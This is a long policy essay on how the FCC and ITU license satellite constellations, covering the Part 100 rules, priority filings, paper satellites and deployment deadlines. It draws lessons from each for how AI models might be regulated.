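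Grossman (2026) reports in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* that after the Starmind decision, the environmental law group Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental consequences. Opponents could still ask a court to overturn the exemption itself, but they would have to show that the FCC misread NEPA. *Loper Bright*, which helped the FCC disclaim authority over astronomy, could help them here because the court would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation.

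### Part 100 and the "default to yes"

On 22 July 2026, the FCC's three commissioners voted unanimously to change how the agency handles applications by replacing its old satellite rules, Part 25, with new ones called Part 100. The FCC (2026) described the result as a "licensing assembly line". The new rules had not taken effect when the agency published its environmental draft in September.

Under Part 100, an applicant largely certifies that it complies with the technical rules, whereas before it had to give FCC staff more detail to examine. The public then has 15 days to object, half the time it had for Starmind. If the application meets a set of clear criteria, the FCC presumes that a licence would serve the public interest, which the agency calls a "default to yes". The presumption doesn't hold in exceptional circumstances that call for closer review. An applicant that needs a waiver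 is an obvious candidate for that review, since it can't certify that it meets the rule it wants waived.

The presumption formalises a rule already in the Communications Act, which puts the burden on anyone who opposes a new technology to show that it is against the public interest. The FCC relied on that rule when it dismissed the objections to Earendil-1. Part 100 makes the burden heavier in practice because opponents have less time and less information to meet it.

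The FCC's best argument is predictability. A company that doesn't know whether it will wait six months or thirty for a licence finds it hard to raise money, hire engineers or book a rocket. Delay hurts a start-up more than it hurts SpaceX, which already has licences and income, so faster licensing could bring SpaceX more competition. Breaking Defense reported that the Commercial Space Federation, an industry group, welcomed the new rules for reducing the burden on companies. Certification also makes sense where a rule is precise. Staff gain little by recalculating whether every small satellite will fall out of orbit within five years, and the government can punish a company that lies.

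The agency also says speed is necessary to win a "geopolitical race" in space, in which China is the main rival. This is much less convincing, at least for SpaceX, which has about 25 times as many working satellites as China's two big systems had launched by July 2026. Starmind was not urgent either. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Since 2023, NEPA has required agencies to finish an environmental assessment within one year and a full impact statement within two. The FCC could have done both in sequence and still left SpaceX four years to launch the first satellite.

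Critics of Part 100 object that it suits routine systems much better than unusual ones. An astronomer needs more than 15 days to simulate how a new constellation would affect a telescope, especially if the applicant gives few details about its satellites' size and shape. The leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee asked the FCC to postpone the vote. FCC chairman Brendan Carr replied afterwards that the order would keep the agency "firmly within the scope of its statutory authority", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026).

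That answer may be correct, but it doesn't address the criticism, because an agency can stay within its authority and still approve a system that harms people in ways it may not consider. Faster approval also leaves others less time to step in. A presumption in favour of approval is sensible where the rules already cover the serious harms, but satellite licensing rules leave out most of the harms that astronomers and environmental groups complained about.

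### Does an agency that promotes an industry approve too much?

The FCC has an explicit duty to encourage new communications technology, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, treats the growth of the space industry as one of the agency's goals. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) describes the present as "a golden age of space innovation". One might suspect that an agency with this attitude will approve too much.

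There is some reason for the suspicion in the history of other American industries. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought it neglected safety. The Minerals Management Service collected the government's offshore oil revenue and also inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill, the government split the agency up.

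But the FCC's duty to promote technology can't fully explain how it handled satellites. The agency had the same duty in 2022, when it treated the second-generation Starlinks much more cautiously, and in 2023, when it issued its first fine over space debris, $150,000 against DISH for failing to move an old satellite far enough out of the way. The people who run an agency, and the president who appoints them, evidently matter at least as much as the wording of its mandate. A duty to promote technology makes it easier for them to approve everything and gives them a legal justification when someone objects.

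Separating the two jobs can also cause the opposite problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work in 1975, had no duty to promote nuclear power. Utilities completed almost none of the reactors they ordered in the decades that followed. The industry blames slow and expensive reviews, but rising construction costs and weak demand for electricity were major causes. In 2024 Congress told the commission to change its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

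Companies fear that if a regulator had to consider every kind of harm, any objector could block any project. NEPA's record partly supports this fear. The Council on Environmental Quality found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. People also use environmental law for purposes other than protecting the environment. Viasat competed with Starlink and would have benefited from a delay whatever the assessment found.

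Yet the satellite lawsuits show that a broad law doesn't have to give objectors a veto. Neither of the two cases, decided nearly two years apart, kept any satellites on the ground. Viasat asked the court to suspend SpaceX's licence during the case, and the court refused. It then rejected Viasat's environmental claim because a competitor's lost business isn't an environmental injury. DarkSky did have an environmental interest, so the court heard its claim, but SpaceX kept launching while the case was pending.

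Companies are therefore right to worry about delay, but narrowing the agency's mandate is a poor remedy. Congress can limit delay directly by setting deadlines, restricting lawsuits to people with a relevant injury, and letting a project continue during a case unless the harm would be irreversible. With a broad mandate and these limits, the FCC could have assessed Starmind's effects on astronomy and still approved the satellites, but it would have had to explain publicly why they were worth the damage.

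### Harms, objectors and presumptions in AI rules

AI laws have similar gaps, and people can look for them before a regulator first turns an objector away. They can check which harms the law lists, who has a right to be heard, and what happens if nobody proves their case.

A model that was extremely good at political persuasion could comply with California's law and pass the US government's voluntary tests without anyone examining that ability. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly, including harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole". But the code of practice that most developers follow to comply with the Act requires them to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, but they have more discretion about which ones matter.

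A short list of permitted considerations has advantages. It can be limited to harms that testers can measure before release, such as whether a model helps someone break into a computer, and leave out its effect on society, which nobody can measure that early. A regulator free to consider anything could also punish a company for its politics. But a law could keep the list short and still require the regulator to respond to credible evidence of a harm outside its mandate, either by naming the agency that can consider it or by telling the legislature that none can. Under that duty, the FCC would have officially notified Congress about the harm to astronomy years before Starmind.

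Outsiders have more formal rights to object to satellites than to AI models, even after Part 100. More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC about Earendil-1, and the agency had to respond to their main arguments. But when astronomical societies in Argentina and Spain tried to file formal petitions against the licence, the FCC treated the petitions as informal objections because they lacked the required affidavits and proof that the applicant had been sent a copy.

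California lets members of the public report serious AI safety incidents, but this helps only after something has gone wrong. In the EU, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a formal warning. In the United States, a well-connected company may have more influence than either. Amazon's report of a jailbreak led to export controls on Anthropic's models within days, but an academic with the same evidence would have had no official channel for it and no right to an answer.

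The most important evidence about a dangerous model is often too dangerous to publish, so AI regulators can't simply copy the FCC's public comment period. They could instead give a few independent groups confidential access to the model and its test results, and be required to answer the groups' objections in writing. The 15 days in Part 100 would be very short for this review. But developers release new models every few months, so a regulator couldn't allow much more than the 30 days that the government's voluntary testing already allows.

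American law presumes that a developer may release a model, and most of the bills in Congress would keep that presumption. Part 100 also presumes approval of a satellite license, but only after the operator has certified that it meets definite technical limits. A regulator can check whether a satellite came down within five years, whereas a developer that certifies its safeguards as "adequate" is mostly reporting its own opinion. Until testers agree on measurable limits for AI models, a presumption of approval based on the developer's certification would add little to the present system.

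Legislators who create an AI licence would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, a regulator with too few staff will approve models that nobody has examined, but if it counts as refusal, the government can block a company by doing nothing. Automatic approval is acceptable for a hosted model that the regulator can suspend later. For open weights, the law would do better to require a decision and let the developer go to court if it is late.

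All three leading bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The regulator would therefore be more likely to approve too much than too little, though this isn't certain, since the same department forced Anthropic to take its models offline in June. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the regulator its own budget and a director whom the Commerce Secretary can't overrule on safety. Congress should also leave promoting American AI out of the regulator's duties, because many other parts of the government already do that.

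## First-come filing

An FCC licence doesn't bind satellites that other countries license, so it can't protect an American system from their signals. The United States has to file the system with the ITU to get that protection. The filing date matters because the later of two systems generally has to work around the earlier one.

### How a system gets its priority date

*Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (Karina, 2024), a presentation by an ITU staff member, describes the filing procedure. A state begins by sending the ITU a "coordination request", which lists the system's planned orbits, frequencies and signal strengths. The ITU checks that the frequencies are open to that kind of service and identifies other systems that might suffer interference. It publishes the results within about four months, and other states then have four months to comment.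 After that, the states negotiate. The filing state has up to seven years from its request to bring the frequencies into use and have the ITU record them in its Master International Frequency Register.

The priority date is the day the ITU receives the complete request. A company with only a design can therefore take priority over one that is already building satellites, if its government files first.

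Filing first gains an operator less than the system's common name, "first come, first served", suggests. In its rules of procedure, the ITU (2025) says that no state obtains "any particular priority" by starting first, and that coordination is "a two way process". The later state has to seek an agreement, and the earlier one has to negotiate. The earlier filer has an advantage if they can't agree. The ITU can still record the later system if its state shows that it tried to reach an agreement, but the later operator must then eliminate any harmful interference it causes to the earlier system. The earlier operator has no matching duty, so it doesn't need to concede much in the negotiations.

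Suppose Brazil files for a system called Alpha in March 2027, and Kenya files for one called Beta in September. Both want to serve the same customers in the same frequency band. A customer's dish receives signals from a narrow direction, so the systems interfere only when an Alpha satellite and a Beta satellite line up in the sky. Suppose this happens 10% of the time, and neither operator has another satellite in view to switch to. If they split the band equally whenever their satellites line up, each loses half its capacity for a tenth of the time, or 5% overall. If Beta alone has to avoid interference, it loses 10% and Alpha loses nothing.

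If a newcomer had to avoid ten earlier systems, each of which lined up with it 10% of the time, independently of the others, it could transmit freely only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. A large constellation would do much better than a small one, because it usually has another satellite in view that it can switch to.

### Frequencies and full orbits

Recording a system in the register protects its use of frequencies but gives nobody title to an orbit, not even to a fixed position in geostationary orbit. *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit* (Rao and Szumilo, 2026) points out that the ITU has no auction or price for these positions. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory, but the claim never became the rule.

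A second company may therefore fly in the same shell, or narrow band of altitudes, as Starlink, but it would have to steer around thousands of satellites and coordinate its movements with SpaceX. *Orbital Entrenchment*, a 2025 paper by Prasad for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that such crowding makes the early operators' position almost exclusive. Newcomers have to accept tighter limits or use less favourable orbits. The ITU's rules, which Prasad partly blames, cover only radio interference. No treaty obliges the newer satellite to give way in a near miss, so the early operator's advantage in a full shell comes from already occupying it.

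Starmind is an extreme case. It can't claim protection from interference, so it has hardly any priority in its radio bands, but its million satellites would still fill the orbits.

### Why companies file early and ask for too much

Filing is cheap compared with building satellites. Suppose a filing costs $100,000 to prepare, and the frequencies have a one in a hundred chance of turning out to be worth $100 million. The filing is then worth $1 million on average, ten times its cost, even though the company will probably never build anything.

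It is also safer for an operator to file at the start for the largest system it might ever want. If it files for 30,000 satellites, it can build only 3,000 and keep its filing date. But if it files for 3,000 and later wants 30,000, it has to submit a change, and it risks a later date if the change would cause more interference to other systems.

*One million (paper) satellites*, a 2023 paper in *Science* by Falle, Wright and colleagues, suggests other motives for oversized filings. A company may want to impress investors, sell the rights, or hold frequencies until demand or technology catches up. Tonga showed in the 1980s that the rights could be valuable on their own. It filed for 16 geostationary positions, obtained nine and leased them to foreign operators for millions of dollars, according to The Conversation. One rival moved a satellite into a Tongan position in protest.

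Operators sometimes have an innocent reason to file for more geostationary positions than they need. According to a paper on excessive filing written for the ITU's 2015 conference, available from Thailand's regulator, the NBTC, an operator may not know which position will work, and has to start again if it moves too far from the one it filed for.

Companies can also choose which state files for them. SpaceX has used the United States, Norway, Germany and Tonga, and OneWeb has used the United Kingdom, France and Mexico. States charge different fees and differ in how closely they examine plans. Falle and colleagues therefore worry about "flags of convenience", as in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with lax rules. They don't accuse the smaller filing states of bad faith, and they point out that filing gives these states a way into a growing industry.

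Operators sometimes split one constellation across several filings. SpaceX used about 22 filings for its second-generation Starlink satellites. The ITU has found that some operators do this because each part meets a power limit that the whole constellation would exceed. It advises against the practice but had not banned it by 2023.

### A million satellites on paper

Falle and colleagues counted every constellation of ten or more satellites that states filed with the ITU from 2017 through 2022. They used the ITU's database of filings as received and tried to remove repeat filings for the same satellites. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, about 115 times as many as were then working. China filed about 65 of the constellations and the United States about 45.

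Rwanda's September 2021 filing for Cinnamon-937, a system of 337,320 satellites, accounted for about a third of the total. Media reports linked the system to E-Space, a French company. In 2023, France filed for another E-Space system, of 116,640 satellites. The company's chief executive, Greg Wyler, spoke of "at least 30,000 satellites", while its director of product development spoke of "just a few thousand". The trade press reported in 2023 that E-Space had scaled back the Rwandan system, but Prasad still listed it as blocking newcomers in 2025.

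The million satellites in filings are therefore a poor forecast of actual launches. But paper satellites still do harm, because later operators have to negotiate with systems that may never exist, and regulators can't tell which crowded orbits they need to prepare for.

Falle and colleagues propose several remedies:

- limits on the number of satellites in one constellation or in the most desirable orbits
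- higher fees for large filings
- bonds that operators get back once they have removed their satellites from orbit
- action against flags of convenience

A fee for each satellite would be much harder to avoid than a limit on each constellation, which operators could easily get around by splitting their filings. At $1,000 a satellite, Cinnamon-937 would have cost $337 million to file, while a university would pay $10,000 for a system of ten. The ITU's members can adopt such rules at the conferences they hold every few years, and the rules then bind all of them. But they decide by consensus, so states that benefit from large filings can refuse to agree. Members have already rejected fees designed to discourage over-filing. They did agree in 2019 to deadlines for launching constellations, but states filed for more than 900,000 of the million satellites after that.

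In December 2025 China filed for more than 200,000 satellites, according to Monique Taylor's *Starlink, China and the governance of low Earth orbit* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). Taylor, a political scientist, interprets the filings mainly as an effort to keep China's options open until it has enough rockets and to avoid depending on other countries' systems.

Companies had also filed FCC applications covering more than 1.7 million satellites by July 2026, about a million of them SpaceX's, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026). Adding these to the ITU figures could count the same system twice.

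### The FCC's processing rounds

The FCC treats geostationary applications as first come, first served, but it concluded long ago that this would work badly for low-orbit constellations because one system could shut all the others out of a band. It therefore considers applications for these constellations in groups called processing rounds. Under the old rules, the FCC set a cut-off date after receiving the first application for a band, and other companies could join the round by applying before that date. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* explains that systems in the same round generally had equal rights to the spectrum, and priority over systems in later rounds.

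Companies couldn't predict when the next round would open. In August 2021, the FCC announced its second round for the V-band, a range of high frequencies. The deadline for the third was 6 July 2026, according to Exterra JSC's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators*. In between, the FCC often let companies operate without a round.

The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order that created Part 100, replaces these irregular rounds with annual ones. From 2027, the round for each of the main satellite broadband bands will normally open on 1 January and close on 31 October. If Alpha and Beta applied to the FCC six months apart in 2027, they would be in the same round. Unless they agreed otherwise, they would split the band whenever interference between them exceeded a set level.

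If Beta waited until January 2028, it would have to either reach an agreement with Alpha or limit its interference, reducing the data Alpha carries by no more than 3% and the share of time Alpha's service is available by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This protection would end ten years after the FCC granted the first licence in Alpha's round, and the two would then share equally. These rules apply to service in the United States, so the ITU dates still matter elsewhere.

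Under the new rules, an operator that joins a round to get priority must also post a $10 million bond within 30 days of getting its licence. The bond shrinks as the operator launches satellites. An operator that stays out of the round posts no bond, but its system must be compatible with existing and future systems.

The bond is the same whatever the size of the system, so it amounts to $100,000 a satellite for a system of 100 satellites and $100 a satellite for a system of 100,000. It will therefore deter small companies more than large ones from filing speculative applications. SpaceX warned that annual rounds could "invite a barrage of speculative applications". The FCC accepted that processing rounds are "ill-suited to deter 'paper' systems" and said that the bonds and deployment deadlines would deter them.

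But the same order lets companies ask the FCC to send a filing to the ITU before applying for an American licence. The FCC justifies this by saying that other governments already do it for their companies. The United States is thus discouraging paper satellites in its own licensing while making it easier for companies to claim an early filing date at the ITU.

### Reserved capacity and the latecomers' case

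According to Karina, the ITU deals with requests "as they come" in some bands and plans others in advance so that every country has access. Under a plan that states adopted in 1988, each ITU member has a geostationary position and 800 megahertz of spectrum to serve its own territory. A country keeps this allotment even if it never builds a satellite. This protects countries that can't yet afford one, but it leaves useful capacity idle.

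Low orbit has no such plan, and one would be hard to design because no satellite there can stay above one country. States could divide the spectrum instead, but splitting 2,000 megahertz among more than 190 countries would give each about 10 megahertz, far too little for a competitive broadband service. Countries would have to pool their shares or lease them out, as Tonga did with its orbital positions.

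Without reserved capacity, countries that arrive late have a strong complaint about priority by filing date. Prasad calls this the "back of the line" problem. A newcomer has to coordinate with every valid earlier filing, whether or not the satellites exist, and an incumbent keeps its place by replacing old satellites with new ones. Countries that had no space industry when others claimed the best frequencies may never get a fair chance at them. In 2024 India's telecoms regulator advised new systems to explore higher frequencies because the usual bands were too congested. Rain weakens signals more at those frequencies, and the equipment costs more.

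Prasad proposes that the ITU grant rights for a fixed term, perhaps 15 to 20 years. The capacity would then return to a common pool, with some application windows reserved for countries new to space. Prasad expects incumbents to object that expiring rights would discourage investment. That objection looks weak for low-orbit systems, since SpaceX would replace its whole Starlink fleet about three times in 15 years anyway. The FCC already ends priority after ten years, and companies still apply in large numbers.

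Politics is a bigger obstacle, because the states that now hold the rights would have to agree to limit them. Until they do, a country that arrives late gains little by holding back. Taylor argues, for example, that restraint would only make China more likely to depend on other countries' systems.

### Early release in AI

AI models don't use up a shared radio band the way satellites do. If two companies release models with the same abilities, neither model interferes with the other, so the later company doesn't have to accommodate the earlier one. Strict priority by date therefore has no counterpart in AI. Developers do compete for chips and electricity, but they buy those and can't reserve them with an inexpensive filing.

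Early release still brings advantages. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Google had similar technology but no public chatbot, and it hurried to announce one, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement for Bard included a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

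A company with many users can learn from their conversations and complaints, and may train its next model on them. It can also set technical standards. Many of OpenAI's competitors copied the format that other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. This made OpenAI's design a standard, but it also made it easier for customers to switch to a competitor, since they didn't have to rewrite much of their software.

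An early lead in AI can also disappear quickly. In January 2025, the little-known Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, and within about a week its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart. A satellite operator's priority is much more durable because a better competitor can't take it away.

The EU's AI Act resembles first-come filing in that it rewarded developers for releasing early. It gave them until 2 August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into compliance if the models were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Models released later had to comply straight away, so a developer could get up to two more years to comply by releasing a model a day earlier. This advantage is small for a hosted model, which the developer will probably replace within months, but it matters more for open weights, which people can keep using for years.

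Developers can also establish a practice before anyone has decided whether it is allowed. They trained models on copyrighted books without permission, and American courts only began to rule on whether this was legal in 2025. By then, hundreds of millions of people were using the products, so a broad ruling against the practice would have been very disruptive. The same could happen with a dangerous capability, especially if regulators judge each new model by what is already available. Legislators can reduce the incentive to rush by applying new rules to existing models after a few months, though this won't work for weights that are already public.

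### Notice of training runs without a reward

The great merit of an ITU filing is that other countries learn about a system years before it flies. Similar notice of large AI training runs could help governments by giving testers time to prepare. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Developers therefore need to give notice before training starts, based on how much computing they plan to use.

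In October 2023 US President Biden ordered AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. The Commerce Department later proposed quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized its proposal.

A notice rule could easily lead companies to report training runs that exist only on paper if notice came with a benefit. Suppose a government tested models in the order companies gave notice. A company could report ten runs, start two, and hold ten places in the queue. Exempting runs already reported from later rules would have the same effect. The law should say that notice gives the developer no place in a queue, no exemption and no presumption of approval. The FCC's option of a licence without priority shows that a regulator can require companies to apply without giving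 them any claim over later applicants.

Testing capacity is the only thing developers would have to share under this arrangement. A regulator could give out testing places only when a model is ready, and group models that become ready in the same month, much like a processing round. If it couldn't test all of them at once, it could start with the most dangerous.

Removing the reward also removes a reason to give notice. States file with the ITU without being pressed because they want the early date. A developer that gains nothing from giving notice has reasons to delay it, or to plan a training run just below the threshold. The regulator would need penalties for late notice and a way to check compliance, for example by requiring cloud companies to report customers who rent enough chips for a run above the threshold. It would need to inspect developers that use their own data centres.

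Notice of a training run should also be confidential, unlike an ITU filing. States publish satellite plans so that operators can avoid interfering with each other, but AI developers have no such need. A developer that could see when its competitors planned to start training might hurry to start first.

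## Deployment deadlines and staged approval

Satellite regulators use the word "milestone" for two rules with opposite effects. A deployment deadline penalises operators that go too slowly, because they lose the right to launch their remaining satellites if they haven't launched a set share by a certain date. A gate holds back operators that might go too fast by forbidding further launches until they pass a test.

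Deployment deadlines are the main defence against paper satellites, which are filed for but never launched. Deadlines have little use in AI, because an unreleased model doesn't hold up anyone else's release. Staged approval matters much more in AI, and AI companies already have several approval stages of their own.

### The ITU's deadlines

Under the ITU's older rules, a state needed only one working satellite to secure the frequencies for a constellation of thousands. Zhang (2022), in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, describes how ITU members tightened this rule in 2019 with Resolution 35. An operator still has seven years from its filing to get one satellite working. It must then have 10% of the constellation in orbit within two years of that deadline, 50% within five years and 100% within seven. The resolution, which members revised in 2023, applies in the bands that most communications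 constellations use.

An operator that misses a deadline keeps part of its system. According to the resolution's text, which the FCC quotes, the filing shrinks to ten times the number of satellites in orbit if the operator misses the 10% deadline, twice the number in orbit if it misses the 50% deadline, and the number in orbit if it misses the last deadline.

Suppose Brazil's filing for Alpha in March 2027 covers 10,000 satellites. Alpha launches one in time but then misses the next two deadlines.

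| Deadline | Satellites needed | Satellites in orbit | Size of the filing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2034 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| March 2036 | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| March 2039 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| March 2041 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Each cut puts Alpha back on schedule, since 400 is 10% of 4,000 and 1,200 is half of 2,400. Alpha loses only satellites it was unlikely to build, and it keeps its 2027 filing date for the others. This is fair to an operator that is late but serious, but less fair to Kenya's Beta, which has to negotiate with a 10,000-satellite system until 2036 even though at most 400 of the satellites exist.

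One satellite would have been enough to hold Alpha's place for those nine years. The ITU publishes a list of systems subject to the resolution, and several of them seem to have passed the first step this way. An American filing for 1,584 satellites and a British one for 882 each appear to have one satellite in orbit.

### The FCC's deadlines and Amazon's request

The FCC sets its own deadlines, which run from the date of the licence. Its old rules gave an operator six years to launch half of a low-orbit constellation and nine to launch all of it. An operator that missed the halfway deadline could then launch only replacement satellites. It also forfeited a bond, which grew over the six years to a maximum of $5 million.

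The FCC's rules were much stricter than the ITU's. If Alpha had held an American licence and had 400 satellites in orbit at the halfway deadline, the FCC would have capped it at 400. The FCC wrote in June 2026 that it "has strictly enforced established milestone schedules". But operators often ask for more time. TechFreedom's *Assembly Line Breaks Down* (2026) has a section titled "A Never-Ending Cascade of Extension Requests".

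Amazon made the most important request for relief from a deployment deadline. Its licence of July 2020 required it to have 1,616 satellites working by 30 July 2026 and all 3,232 by 30 July 2029. In January 2026, when it had launched only 180, it asked the FCC to extend the halfway deadline by two years or waive it. Amazon blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather and government launches that took priority over its own. It had spent more than $10 billion on the system. By June it had 331 satellites in orbit, according to Quartz (2026).

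SpaceX, which competes with Amazon, opposed the request. It was willing to let Amazon keep launching, but wanted the FCC to move the missing satellites to a later processing round, where they would have lower priority.

The FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), issued on 5 June, let Amazon continue launching after July 2026 but kept the 2029 deadline. In return, Amazon had to forfeit its bond if it missed the halfway deadline. Satellites launched after that date would also lose their priority over systems from later rounds until Amazon reached 1,616 satellites or until 30 March 2028, whichever came first. Amazon could shorten this loss of priority by five months by certifying that it had built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and booked the launches.

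The FCC's main reason for not applying its usual cap to Amazon was competition. SpaceX was the only company selling Americans broadband from low Earth orbit, and the cap would have protected it from its strongest American rival. The bond was too small to threaten Amazon, at less than a tenth of one per cent of what the company had spent. A regulator will rarely impose a penalty that destroys a project the public wants, and a company that has spent billions knows this. The FCC was willing to impose a temporary loss of priority because that penalty was mild.

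Amazon missed the July deadline by a wide margin. To get all 3,232 satellites into orbit by July 2029, it would have to launch almost three a day from late November 2026, roughly five to seven times its pace since June. It will probably need another waiver.

### Longer deadlines under Part 100

In July 2026 the FCC added a similar penalty in its new Part 100 rules. An operator whose system is in a processing round still has six years to launch half its satellites and nine to launch them all. If it misses the halfway deadline, the system now moves to the round open at that time, and the operator may keep launching. If it misses the final deadline, the FCC caps the system at the number of satellites already in orbit.

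Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* explains that the FCC released the old bond once half the constellation was in orbit, while the new $10 million bond falls gradually to zero at 90% deployment. An operator that launches quickly therefore frees its money sooner.

Systems outside processing rounds post no bond and follow the ITU's timetable, counted from the date of the licence, but the FCC rejected Amazon's suggestion that it also adopt the ITU's gentler penalties. An operator with 400 of its 10,000 satellites in orbit after nine years would be authorised to operate only 400 under the FCC's rule, compared with 4,000 under the ITU's.

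Viasat warned that the longer timetable would encourage companies to ask for more satellites than they could launch. TechFreedom (2026) likewise told the FCC that relaxed deadlines would invite speculative applications. SpaceX made the same argument about systems in processing rounds, and the FCC kept the shorter deadlines for those systems. For systems outside processing rounds, the FCC answered that an operator without priority can't keep others out of a band and has to pay annual regulatory fees anyway.

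That is a good answer for radio frequencies, but it doesn't help anyone who has to plan around the satellites themselves. An astronomer designing a telescope for the 2030s, or a company choosing an altitude, needs to know whether a licensed constellation will have a thousand satellites or a million.

### Starmind's timetable

Starmind's deadlines follow the ITU timetable. SpacePolicyOnline lists the dates, from which the required pace is easy to calculate.

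| Deadline | Total satellites required | Average launched per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

These figures leave out replacements. If each satellite lasts five years, the first 100,000 will wear out during the last two years of the timetable. SpaceX would then have to launch about 820 satellites a day.

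Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that SpaceX has clearance for about 145 launches a year of its Starship rocket, which has reached orbit twice. Canales used to work at Viasat, which opposed the application, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. To launch half a million satellites in two years at that rate, each rocket would have to carry about 1,700 of them, every one at least 70 metres across when unfolded. SpaceX may well get permission for more launches by 2038, but it says it would need thousands a year, and Canales expects a pilot fleet at most.

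The deadlines therefore do almost nothing to filter out an unrealistic plan at the start. SpaceX posted no bond, and with one satellite in orbit it can keep its claim to a million until November 2035. The FCC's old timetable would have required half a million satellites in orbit by November 2032, a year before the new rules require the first one.

Missing a deadline would not hurt SpaceX much either. Suppose it has 50,000 satellites in orbit in November 2035 and the FCC caps Starmind at that number. SpaceX could apply again for the other 950,000, because Starmind, unlike Amazon's constellation, has hardly any valuable priority to lose. The FCC would presume that the new application served the public interest if it complied with the rules.

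Meeting a deadline also doesn't show whether a system is harmful or useful. A company that launched all million satellites on time would meet every requirement in the timetable, regardless of their effect on the night sky.

### Whether deadlines reward haste

Deadlines can push companies to launch before they are ready, because compliance depends on how many satellites an operator has in orbit, regardless of how bright or reliable they are. An operator that stops launching for a year to fix a fault has a year less to meet its deadline.

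The FCC can grant an extension for unforeseen circumstances beyond the operator's control or for "unique and overriding public interest concerns". A company that pauses voluntarily would struggle to show that the delay was beyond its control. It could argue that a safer satellite is in the public interest, but it couldn't be sure the FCC would agree when it decided to pause.

Competition for customers seems to hurry companies more than the deadlines do. SpaceX had until March 2024 to launch half of its first Starlink system and did so by the end of 2022. Amazon was under much more pressure from the FCC. It told the agency that it had paid millions of dollars above contract prices to speed up its launches and had expanded its factory to build 30 satellites a week. But it still tested first, launching two prototypes in October 2023, more than halfway through its six years, before it began building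 satellites in large numbers.

The charge is stronger when a regulator sets a deadline for deployment and also imposes conditions that must be met before deployment can begin. According to Greenberg Traurig, the deadline for a conditional licence runs from the date the FCC issues it, even if the operator can't launch until it has met the conditions. Time spent meeting the conditions therefore reduces the time left for launching.

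The second-generation Starlink satellites show the same problem. The FCC approved the first 7,500 in December 2022 and another 7,500 three years later, but it counted the deadlines for all 15,000 from the first approval. SpaceX must have half of them working by 1 December 2028 and the rest by December 2031, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). SpaceX launches often enough that it can probably meet these deadlines, but a smaller company might rush. The FCC could avoid the problem by stopping the clock while an operator waits at an approval gate or pauses to fix a documented safety fault.

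### The gates on second-generation Starlinks

When the FCC approved the first 7,500 of the 29,988 satellites SpaceX wanted, it confined them to altitudes of 525 to 535 km. It also set a limit on dead satellites, measured in "object-years". Each satellite that failed and couldn't leave orbit under its own power added the number of years it would take to fall. If the total went above 100, SpaceX had to stop launching until it had dealt with the failures to the FCC's satisfaction.

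A dead satellite at about 530 km takes up to five years to fall, so 20 of them could use up the whole allowance. That is about 0.27% of 7,500 satellites, a fairly strict limit. At 480 km, where a dead satellite falls in about a year, SpaceX could have had around 100 failures. At 1,000 km, where one can stay up for centuries, a single failure could have halted the launches.

The object-year limit is one of the best rules in American satellite licensing. It measures something close to the actual harm, which is how long dead satellites endanger others. It gives operators a reason to fly low and build reliable satellites, and lets them decide how. Outsiders can check operators' figures because radar stations track dead satellites.

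SpaceX does not seem to have come near the limit. The FCC noted only two failed disposals in the first year, according to Particle News' *FCC authorizes 7500 more Starlink Gen2 satellites bringing total to 15000*. At those altitudes, two dead satellites would add at most about ten object-years. The low figure suggests that SpaceX builds reliable satellites, but it also means nobody has seen whether the FCC would order the world's largest satellite operator to stop.

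The FCC's second control on deployment was its refusal to approve all 29,988 satellites at once, and it was much vaguer than the first. The agency had set a number that would halt SpaceX's launches, but no number that would qualify the company for the next group of satellites. When it approved the second group in January 2026, it still withheld approval for all the satellites that SpaceX wanted to fly above 600 km. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that the agency was concerned about safety at higher altitudes and the satellites' limited record in orbit.

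The FCC's *Request for Deployment and Operating Authority* (2026) also let SpaceX change the satellites' design, use more frequencies and fly in new orbits. The agency admitted that the upgraded satellites "remain untested on orbit", so the first group's good record came from a different design. The FCC approved the second group while opponents' petitions to reconsider its 2022 approval were still pending.

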